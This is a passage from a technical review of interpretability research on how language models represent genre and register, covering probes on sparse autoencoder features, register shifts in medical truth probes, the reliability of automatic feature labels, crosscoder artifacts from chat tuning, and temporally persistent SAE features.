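### Dictionary features as inputs to a probe

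If each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary stands for one thing, a probe built on a few features might learn faster, or be harder to fool, than a probe on raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Gemma-2-9B and replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. Only a few of their 113 yes-or-no tasks concern document type, such as recognising Python code, spam, or text written by ChatGPT. They measured each probe's performance by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where chance is 0.5.

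The dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The team then simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Adding dictionary probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, and the researcher chose one in 14 of the 113 tasks. Dictionary probes also brought no overall gain when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

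Dictionary features also often performed worse when the text changed. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. A feature for contracts could be similarly narrow, and tests that used only English contracts would not reveal it.

These comparisons used only the last token of each text, which makes it harder to detect anything that shows up gradually over a document. On 60 of the tasks, the team also built dictionary probes from each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. This raised the dictionary probes' win rate against last-token probes on raw activations from 2.2% to 19.6%. Raw-activation probes can also use the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token, and when the team added such probes to the comparison,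 the dictionary probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

The dictionary was more useful for finding out what a probe had learned. One feature separated ChatGPT's text from people's with an AUC of 0.82 and was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the team to check how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could use the last token to help tell them apart. An ordinary probe had learned much the same cue, and on 2.8 million tokens from The Pile it was most active on punctuation. Researchers could have found the flaw with either method, but the dictionary makes the search quicker because many of its features already have descriptions.

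Dictionary features may also help with mislabeled data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, a single dictionary feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than an ordinary probe did. Register labels are also noisy, so the same approach might be worth trying on CORE.

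### When the register changes

Register can also interfere with probes for other properties, such as truth. In a medical study, Mishra and colleagues trained truth probes on textbook-style versions of 400 questions and tested them on another 100 in four registers: textbook prose, plain language for patients, clinical notes and casual internet English. The next table gives the AUROC on textbook prose and the average drop after each kind of change.

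| Model | Textbook AUROC | Other registers | Other medical specialties | Another exam collection (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | −0.064 | −0.053 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | −0.085 | −0.010 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | −0.126 | −0.016 | −0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | −0.104 | −0.045 | −0.20 |
| Mean | 0.775 | −0.095 | −0.031 | −0.21 |

Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, caused the largest drop in all four models. The mean drop for register ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on how the team chose the layer, but it was always smaller than the drop for MedMCQA. Training on a mix of all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 in the three non-textbook registers.

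The drop for MedMCQA is harder to explain. The same probes lost only 0.12 on a third collection, the medical part of a benchmark called MMLU, so moving to a new collection does not always lower scores this much. The question format did not cause the drop either, because rewriting MedMCQA items in the style of the training questions left the score at 0.56. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. A probe for research articles that is trained on ArXiv may also fail on some other sources.

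A little algebra helps to interpret the register result. Suppose a change of register adds the same vector **d** to the activation for every statement. The probe's score, before conversion to a probability, then changes from

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b \quad\text{to}\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}+b .$$

Shifting the probe's score by the same amount for every statement in a register keeps the statements in the same order and leaves the AUROC within that register unchanged. The observed drops must come from some less uniform change. A uniform shift would, however, move the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect", and in one of the models the best cutoff did vary from 0.04 to 1.00 between registers. That fits with a register direction that overlaps with the probe's, though the test sets were small and the probes' scores were already poor estimates of probability.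 A probe with a fixed cutoff could fail on clinical notes even if it still ranked them well.

### From a readable label to a used one

Results like these invite an argument in three steps:

1. A probe can tell from the activations that a new passage is a patent.
2. So the model represents the category "patent".
3. So the model uses this representation to predict the next token.

The probe may be relying on a correlated cue, like the full stops in the ChatGPT task, in which case its success would not show that the model represents patents. Genre corpora contain many such cues. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) uses a corpus in which each of six genres comes from a single source. For example, the reviews are from Amazon, the instructions from Stack Exchange, and the encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. Each genre also leans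 towards certain topics.

The best reply is to vary these properties separately. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps* does some of this by splitting the texts into on-topic and off-topic groups. The Pile probes had no comparable control, because the nine sources differ in subject, markup and style at the same time. The patent neuron therefore responds to something common in the background sections of US patents and rare in the other eight sources. That feature may well be the language of patents, but the probe alone is not enough to establish that.

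Another objection is that a high-capacity probe, meaning one that can do a lot of computation by itself, could work out the document type from the first layer, because activations are computed from the text. Gurnee and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which GPT-3 itself is the probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, makes the same point about ordinary multilayer probes.

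Linear probes are the usual way to keep a probe from constructing a category itself, but even a linear probe can combine features that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model has one direction for legal subject matter and one for numbered clauses, each either 0 or 1, and none for contracts. A linear probe can add the two values and label a text a contract whenever the sum exceeds 1.5. Contracts score 2, while court opinions and assembly manuals score 1. The probe therefore always identifies contracts correctly, even though the model never combined the two properties.

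Sparse probes can help show whether the model combines features into a category or the probe does. A probe restricted to one neuron (*k* = 1) has nothing to combine, so if it separates contracts from both court opinions and manuals, the model must have done the combining. If only a larger *k* works, the category might be stored across several polysemantic neurons, or it might be a union of narrower categories, as when one neuron marks ArXiv papers and another marks PubMed abstracts. Researchers can test for a union by checking whether only one of the neurons is usually active on any given document.

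A control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, tests a probe's capacity more directly by giving it arbitrary labels to learn. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones means little. Two of the studies above used related controls. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on a copy of Mistral with random weights, and these did worse than the classifiers on the real model, which shows that training Mistral made genre easier to read from its activations. But training also makes topic easier to read, so the control does not rule out topic as the cue, although the team took it as evidence against spurious correlations. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels during training, and the AUROC fell to 0.488, about chance. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every cue at once, so it cannot show which cue the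 real probe used.

A label can also be easy to read from the activations and still play no part in the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicate a person's gender and occupation and whether the person is alive, but removing such neurons one at a time hardly changed the model's answers to questions about these facts. The neurons might only respond to a fact already computed elsewhere in the model, or other neurons might perform the same function. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

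Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a feature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by a label. In Llama 3.1 8B, holding all but about 200 neurons at their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the parents are". Neurons did about as well as dictionary features on this test. In a second test, on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These results support the earlier decision to look for document types in single neurons.

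The same method, as used in the verb test, would miss a patent neuron. It scores each neuron by multiplying its estimated influence by the difference in its activation between two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". A neuron that marks the kind of text would have nearly the same activation on both, so its score would be close to zero even if the model relied on it heavily. Finding such a neuron would require pairs of texts that have the same content but differ in kind, such as a patent's description of a hinge and a forum post about the same hinge.

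## Dictionary features that mark a kind of text

Because nobody tells a sparse autoencoder what to look for, somebody has to work out afterwards what each of its features marks.

### Context and token-in-context features

A context feature is active on most tokens of one kind of text and on few tokens of any other. A token-in-context feature is active on one particular token, but only when that token occurs in one kind of text. Take a sentence from a lease:

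> The Lessee shall pay the rent to the Lessor on the first day of each month.

A context feature for legal text would be active on almost every token, including ordinary words like "day" and "month". A feature for "the" in legal text would be active three times, not counting the capitalised "The", which is a separate token. It would be inactive on every "the" in a recipe.

A feature for the word "Lessee" is neither a context feature nor a token-in-context feature, although it too would be active almost exclusively in leases. It responds to a rare word and needs no information about the surrounding text. Being active only in legal text is therefore not enough to put a feature in either category. A context feature must also be active on the ordinary words of a lease, and a token-in-context feature must be inactive on its token in other kinds of text.

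In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. But their feature for "the" in mathematics is also active on words like "special" and "this", which come before nouns in much the same way.

### Testing a single feature

The same team tested a few features in detail, including the one for Arabic script. They first needed a way to measure how Arabic a piece of text is without using the feature. For a string *s*, they estimated

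$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which compares how likely the string is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the training data overall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A token that occurs only in Arabic script is therefore 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as likely there as overall, which gives a score of about 6.6. A token that is equally common everywhere scores 0.

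Specificity, which the probe literature calls precision, is how often the context is present when the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and is about 620 times more common there than in the data as a whole. The Arabic share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its strength exceeds 5.

Sensitivity measures the reverse, whether the feature is usually active when the context is present, and the feature does less well on this. In random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different feature was active instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature is typically active only on the second.

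Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the score was 0.74. For two rare signals that are either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.81, that would put sensitivity at about 0.74²/0.81, or 68%, but this estimate is crude because the feature's strength varies.

| Context | Basis of the score | Correlation | Main source of disagreement |
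|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | Random strings of A, T, C and G | 0.80 | The score misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | The script's Unicode characters | 0.74 | Other features cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew script | The script's Unicode characters | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first part of many split characters |
| Base64, an encoding of binary data as text | Random strings of letters, digits, "+" and "/" | 0.38 | The score is also high for other codes |

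The figure for base64 is low mostly because of flaws in the score. Hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, score high because they look so unlike ordinary text, but the dictionary has a separate feature for them. It also has other base64 features, such as one for single digits. The DNA feature was also usually right where it disagreed with the score.

An alphabet or a set of characters defines each of these contexts, which makes them easy cases, and Bricken and colleagues say they chose them for that reason. They give text about fantasy games as an example of a context for which a simple score would be hard to write. No set of characters defines a contract, so a test of a legal feature would need a classifier or a source label, and a good feature would score lower wherever that label was too narrow.

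A feature can be active mainly in code without reflecting anything the model has learned about code. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, but some were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code.

### Law, forums, code and fiction

Most published features for harder kinds of text come with only an automatic label, a short description that a language model writes after reading passages where the feature is strongly active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists the labels of 25 randomly chosen features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Two of the labels concern legal text and four concern code. Most of the others name subjects, such as salt, roofs or air conditioning.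 If the sample is representative, the share of labels that mention a kind of text could be from about a tenth to nearly half.

One of the two legal features is in layer 0, where attention has moved information between tokens only once, so the feature probably responds to legal vocabulary. The other is in layer 20 and could depend on much more of the passage.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing collections of text, includes feature descriptions for whole document types. It lists "Legal or court-related document" beside "Formal, structured language typical of legal texts", which is close to the distinction between genre and register. It also lists the question-and-answer format of technical forums separately from discussion of programming languages, which separates format from topic. Another feature description covers research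 abstracts. Published examples for encyclopedia entries are scarce. One possible example is a description of technical jargon whose examples include "disambiguation", Wikipedia's word for pages that list the meanings of a title.

*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of machine-written text, describes one feature that is active on informal, opinionated speech, such as a Reddit post, and another that is active on advice in the form "You should". Strongly increasing the informal-speech feature made a model add needless background to its answers, which has no obvious connection with informality.

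Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one language. Two of the English features they show, both in layer 15, seem to divide English by register. According to the automatic labels, one responds to conversation, with its fillers, hesitations and repetitions, and the other to formal or factual writing, with its numbers, dates and proper nouns. A study that used a test corpus of only one register could easily have missed one of them.

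Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) did considerably more testing for fiction in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They trained a dictionary on a book-writing model they built from Ministral 3 14B. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which the team merged into a list of 1,632. The language model then marked the tokens where each pattern occurred, and the team looked for dictionary features active on those tokens. They renamed the candidate features to fit the passages that activated them, then altered each one to see whether this changed the book-writing model's preference between two words, such as "conflict" and "peace".

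Six mechanisms remained. The strongest was a feature for high-stakes conflict. Removing it lowered the log-odds of the expected word by 0.85 on average, which cuts the odds by more than half, and the effect went in the expected direction in 79% of 24 test cases. A feature with no effect would score about 50%. A feature for immediate threats did about as well as the strongest, at 83%, and the other four mechanisms scored between 44% and 62%. The broadest of the six, a group of features for explanatory prose about plot and conflict, scored only 53% over 216 cases.

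Renaming often replaced broad genre labels with labels for narrower narrative operations, such as raising the stakes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a single "novel" feature. The method may have contributed to the result, because a contrast between two words is a poor test of a feature that slightly changes the probability of hundreds of words.

| Kind of text | Model and layer | Dictionary size | What the feature is active on | Evidence |
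|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | About 16,000 | Case information and citations | Automatic label only, in Grindrod |
| Code | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | About 16,000 | Structured comments and annotations | Automatic label only, in Grindrod |
| Scientific citations | One-layer model | 4,096 | Abbreviation for *PLOS ONE* | Checked by hand by Bricken and colleagues |
| HTML | One-layer model | 512 | The "<" character | Checked by hand by Bricken and colleagues |
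| Conversation | Llama 3.2 1B, layer 15 | About 131,000 | Fillers, idioms, repetitions | Automatic label, from Andrylie and colleagues |
| Fiction | Model built from Ministral 3 14B | 82,944 | High-stakes conflict | Tested by intervention by Zierstek and colleagues |

Researchers are releasing dictionaries faster than they are testing them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents dictionaries for three sizes of Qwen3, but its case study is about making the model refuse requests. He, Wang and colleagues trained the dictionaries on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, so the dictionaries may be a poor place to look for features of song lyrics or casual chat.

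### Features that appear with chat training

Chat transcripts are a special case because a model may not be trained on many of them until after its main training. Developers take a base model, which has learned to continue any text, and train it further on conversations in a fixed template with markers around each turn. Comparing the model before and after this step could show which features chat transcripts produce.

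Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made this comparison at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but two directions, **d**_base and **d**_chat, which rebuild the two models' activations. The relative lengths of the directions then indicate where the feature belongs:

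$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A feature whose directions in the base and chat models are equally long has Δ = 0.5, and one with no base direction has Δ = 1. Earlier work had treated features with Δ near 1 as products of chat training.

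Many of the features that look unique to the chat model are artifacts. The usual crosscoder's training loss penalizes the length of each direction, so training may drop a small contribution to the base model. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and that the penalty is 1 per unit of length. Including the base part in full adds 0.4 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error. Training therefore removes the base direction, and the feature looks unique to the chat model even though the base model has it at 40% of the strength. Artifacts also arise when the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the chat model and different features for the same concept in the base model.

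To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each apparently new feature they needed to best reconstruct the base model's activations. For many features, the amount was well above zero. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length, and this largely removed the problem.

The features that remained respond to the template's markers, personal questions to the assistant, false information and several kinds of requests that the model refuses. Adding the chat-specific features also moved the base model's predictions closer to the chat model's. Only some of these features mark a type of document. The template features do, because they respond to the layout of a chat transcript. A refusal feature concerns what the assistant should do next, and could stay inactive throughout a friendly conversation.

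### What an automatic label is worth

A plausible label can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) found that its strongest activation was consistently on the word "forever".

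Labels can also describe formatting that the labelling prompt added. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model label 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. Their prompt put double angle brackets around the tokens that activated each feature. Several of the resulting labels mention text inside double angle brackets, so they probably describe the prompt's highlighting. If so, a researcher searching these labels for markup features would get some false matches.

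Researchers usually check a label by giving it to a second language model and asking it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The labels for Andrylie and colleagues' language features had a median accuracy of about 75% on this test, where guessing would give 50%. Precision averaged 0.85 but recall only 0.64, so the labels missed over a third of the passages that activated the features. This weakness is predictable when labels come from a handful of examples. For a similar reason, Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation strengths for their human ratings, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning only if one looks at just their strongest activations.

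Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in scores. Its experiments change which model writes the label and how the label is worded, but use the same model to score every label.

A more basic problem is that a label may fit the passages it was based on but not other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without loss, so a researcher can change only the script. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described the content. The next table shows how often such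 a feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The selection rule favours English and Russian, so it exaggerates their advantage over Serbian, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. Labels from two different language models gave nearly the same results, so the problem is probably with the feature, which covers less than its label suggests.

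Karne tested labels for content, so the figures don't apply directly to genre. Still, a feature labelled "legal documents" based on American court opinions could easily be inactive on a Serbian judgment, and the label wouldn't show this. Rewording within English did much less damage, so the problem is probably smaller for features that only have to work in English.

### Counting language features and genre features

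It is natural to ask how many features of this sort a model has. For languages, Andrylie and colleagues provide a systematic count. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on text in 15 languages and recorded, for each feature, the share of tokens in each language on which it was active. They kept a feature if it passed three tests:

1. In at least one language, it was active on more than 10% of tokens.
2. In at least one language, it was active somewhere in at least 98% of the texts.
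3. No other language reached half of its highest share.

A feature active on 40% of French tokens would pass the third test if it was active on at most 15% of the tokens in any other language, but not if it reached 25% in Spanish. Of about two million features across all layers, 540 (roughly 0.03%) passed, an average of 36 per language. Most were in the middle and late layers. Counting how often these features were active was enough to identify the language of new texts about as well as fastText, a standard classifier.

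The count of 540 depends on the thresholds. The first threshold excludes nearly all token-in-context features, because a feature for one French word in one grammatical position would rarely be active on a tenth of French tokens. The count therefore covers only the broad context features for languages, and a looser definition would give a much larger number.

No comparable count for genre seems to exist. Grindrod's sample doesn't provide one, because it counts a feature for a single code keyword the same as a feature that is active throughout a program. Researchers could apply the same three tests to registers from CORE, but the results would be harder to interpret. Professional translators can put the same sentence into 15 languages, which controls for topic, but it is hard to write the same content as a recipe, a court opinion and a song. Registers also overlap in ways that languages mostly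 don't. A feature for formal writing would be active in contracts, research articles and news, so it would fail the third test even though it is what the researcher was looking for. Andrylie and colleagues also counted features shared by several languages, and a genre count would likewise need to include features shared by several genres.

### Do these features detect genre or punctuation?

These examples may not show that any feature represents a genre. Court opinions contain many citations, code contains many brackets, and chat logs contain many line breaks. The features may respond only to these marks, and researchers may be adding the genre themselves when they name the features.

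*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* reaches this conclusion from a small experiment on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). The experiment used 70 short texts in seven categories, including Python code, mathematics, and formal and conversational prose. For each category, it took the five features with the highest peak strength and chose the one that was strongly active on the most texts inside the category relative to texts outside it. The mathematics feature responded to operators such as "+" and "=", and the Python feature to closing brackets, colons and keywords. Formal and conversational prose, which have no distinctive symbols, had much weaker specialized features.

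This is weak evidence. LessWrong, the forum hosting the post, automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies on a language model, and the post expresses low confidence that the results apply to larger models. The method is also biased towards its conclusion, because choosing features by peak strength selects those that respond sharply to particular tokens. A context feature that was moderately active on every word of a formal letter would not have been a candidate, or would have fallen below the threshold for strong activity.

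Larger studies better support the idea that a feature may respond to punctuation or layout. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's labels include large groups for sentence endings, dashes, bullets and menu symbols. Kantamneni and colleagues' feature for ChatGPT's writing was active mainly on full stops. A feature for question-and-answer forums could likewise depend only on the layout of a forum page.

This objection matters for prose registers, where a feature for legal language should still activate when headings and citations are removed. It is weaker for kinds of text such as HTML, which is largely defined by its angle brackets, and contracts, where numbered clauses are part of what makes the document a contract.

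A feature can be active on a full stop without detecting full stops. Karne recorded activations only at the final token of each sentence, which was presumably a punctuation mark in most cases. Yet the overlap in active features (shared features divided by all features active on either sentence) averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The model had evidently collected information about the whole sentence by the time it reached the end. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from Llama Scope, a public collection.

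Serbian sentences written in both scripts had a feature overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for English sentences and their reworded versions. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) also found that Serbian sentences shared more features across scripts than with paraphrases in the same script, even though the two scripts have no tokens in common. If the features depended mainly on the visible characters, the same-script paraphrases would have shared more.

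Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes, in preliminary results on several Claude models, a feature that responds to eyes largely regardless of format. It is active on the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters or in SVG, a code for describing images, and on prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed any comments that might identify the drawings. The feature's activation depends on the surrounding characters. An "@" alone does not activate it, but an "@" after a few lines that outline a head does. In SVG, a small circle activates it only if a larger circle for the face comes first.

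That shows that a dictionary can separate content from format, and that a feature's activity on a character may depend on much more than the character. But it is the opposite of a document-type feature, so it can't show that genre features are equally abstract.

Token-in-context features are more direct evidence that features can track kinds of text. A feature that is active on "the" in a proof but not in a recipe must use information from earlier in the passage. That information might just be a backslash or a bracket a few tokens back, and the published examples mostly don't rule this out. To rule it out, a feature would have to be active on the ordinary words of legal or mathematical prose that has no special symbols or layout.

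## How a whole document's type shows up across tokens and features

Genre is a property of a whole document, but a standard SAE encodes the activation at one token position at a time, and its training usually mixes tokens from many documents in random order. That activation can still carry information about genre, because attention has already moved information from earlier tokens into it. If a model represents every word of a lease as legal text, an SAE can detect this at any of them. But the training loss does not favour one feature that stays active throughout the lease over a different feature for each word.

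Looking at single tokens could miss a document's type. The relevant feature may activate only occasionally, even though its signal lasts longer than each activation. Or the type may be represented only by a combination of features, such as one for question-and-answer layout and one for software vocabulary in the case of a programming forum.

### How long a feature's signal lasts

To measure duration, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* takes the tokens on which a feature is active and looks at the model's activation τ tokens later. The persistence of feature *j* is

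$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]},$$

where *f* is the feature's strength, *p* is how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, and 𝔼 is an average over tokens. Suppose *p* is 0.2 on average, 2.2 when the feature is active, and 0.7 at a distance of 64 tokens. Then R(64) = (0.7 − 0.2)/(2.2 − 0.2) = 0.25, so a quarter of the original rise remains.

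The team computed persistence for ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using documents from The Pile. As a control, it joined intact sentences from different documents, so that neighbouring sentences were unrelated. In real documents, persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested, whereas in the control it fell to about zero well before that. The team fitted both curves with a power law, τ^−β, and found β ≈ 0.32 for real documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. With these fits, persistence at 64 tokens would be about 26% of its value at 1 token in a real document, but 2 or 3% in the control.

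So these features respond partly to properties of the document, not just of the sentence. The experiment can't identify which properties matter, because sentences from one document share a topic, a register, a source and usually an author, and shuffling breaks all of these links at once. The measure also doesn't distinguish information that the model carries forward from information that the text keeps repeating. A feature that responded only to the word "Lessee" would look persistent in a lease because the word keeps coming up.

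A second test suggests that an ordinary SAE loses only a little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring earlier tokens. The test added some of the features active on earlier tokens back into each reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of the remaining error when the features came from the previous token and 0.22% when they came from 32 tokens back. Features from unrelated documents didn't reduce the error.

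### Training features to last

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss so that some features would stay active for longer. They set aside 20% of the dictionary and rewarded those features for having similar strengths on adjacent tokens. For a batch of *N* pairs of adjacent tokens, each pair from a different place in the data, half of the added loss is

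$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp s\big(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(k)}\big)},$$

where **z** lists the strengths of the chosen features and *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists in the same proportions and 0 for two with no active features in common. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens.

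The sum in the denominator stops training from making every feature constant. In a batch of two pairs, if each token has a similarity of 1 with its neighbour and 0 with the token from the other pair, the loss is ln(1 + 1/*e*), or about 0.31. If the features had the same strengths on all text, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours features that are steady within a passage and different between passages, which fairly describes both genre features and topic features.

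Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and plotted the eight most active features. Different features turned on and off near the boundaries between texts and stayed fairly steady in between. The *Animal Farm* article activated a feature labeled "historical literature and academic writing". Features from ordinary dictionaries were noisier or stayed active across all four texts. But the four texts differ in genre, topic and source, so the plot doesn't show which of these the features follow. Some features also remained active in later, unrelated passages. On a forum page that contains a contract, such a feature could still indicate a forum post well into the contract.

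The distance between paired tokens also matters. When the team paired each token with a random one from the preceding 25 instead of its immediate neighbour, probes became 11 percentage points better at identifying which passage a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Accuracy on the passage's subject hardly changed.

This design requires researchers to decide in advance how many features should last. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* leaves that to training. Each feature has a running state *h*, which combines its previous value with the feature's strength *a* on the current token:

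$$h^{(t)}=\lambda\,h^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)}.$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states, and training chooses a separate λ for every feature. Once a feature turns off, its state shrinks by a factor of λ at each token, so the state's half-life is ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens:

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | Median feature, Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
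| 0.5 | 1 | For comparison |
| 0.918 | 8 | Slowest published example, Gemma 2 2B |
| 0.99 | 69 | For comparison |
| 0.999 | 693 | Upper limit set by the team |

The limit would allow a feature to span several pages, but the learned decay times were much shorter. The median λ rose with model size, from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, but even 0.338 gives a half-life of less than one token. Longer training passages made little difference. Even the cosmology feature, with λ = 0.918, would lose almost all of its state over a long sentence if nothing renewed it. Features like this can stay active for hundreds of tokens only because the text, or the context already in the model's activations, keeps reactivating them.

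### Slow features follow the subject

The team called the 1% of features with the highest λ slow, which gives 164 features out of 16,384. To find out what they track, it joined exam questions from five subjects in MMLU, such as astronomy and European history, and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. The AUCs for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Input to the probe | 1% of features | All features |
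|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary, random features | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary dictionary with a running average, λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent dictionary, random features | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent dictionary, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest features contain nearly all the subject information in the persistent dictionary, and finding them required no subject labels. But the best score in the table comes from an ordinary dictionary and a plain running average. Activations rebuilt from that average account for only about a quarter of the variance, compared with 73% for the persistent dictionary, but this doesn't matter if the only goal is to classify text. The learned λ values are mainly useful for narrowing the search to a few features.

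Slow features aren't active on most tokens of a passage, so they are not context features in the usual sense. They activate more often than fast features on punctuation and conjunctions, and less often on nouns. Before the running average is applied, their strengths fluctuate more than those of ordinary features. In a sequence of four sentences on four subjects, the slow features' strengths on two tokens were hardly more similar when the tokens came from the same sentence (0.17) than when they came from different sentences (0.14). The similarity of their states was 0.57 higher within a sentence than between sentences.

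Slow features are also harder to describe. On the usual test of automatic labels, they scored 0.84 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the fastest half of the dictionary. The labels describe a feature's activity on individual tokens, so they may miss information that builds up over a passage.

None of this is evidence about genre. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so the experiment varied the subject but held genre nearly constant. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same trends when they ran their probes on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by domain. Those sources cover a wider range of text, but FineFineWeb's domains are closer to topics than to genres.

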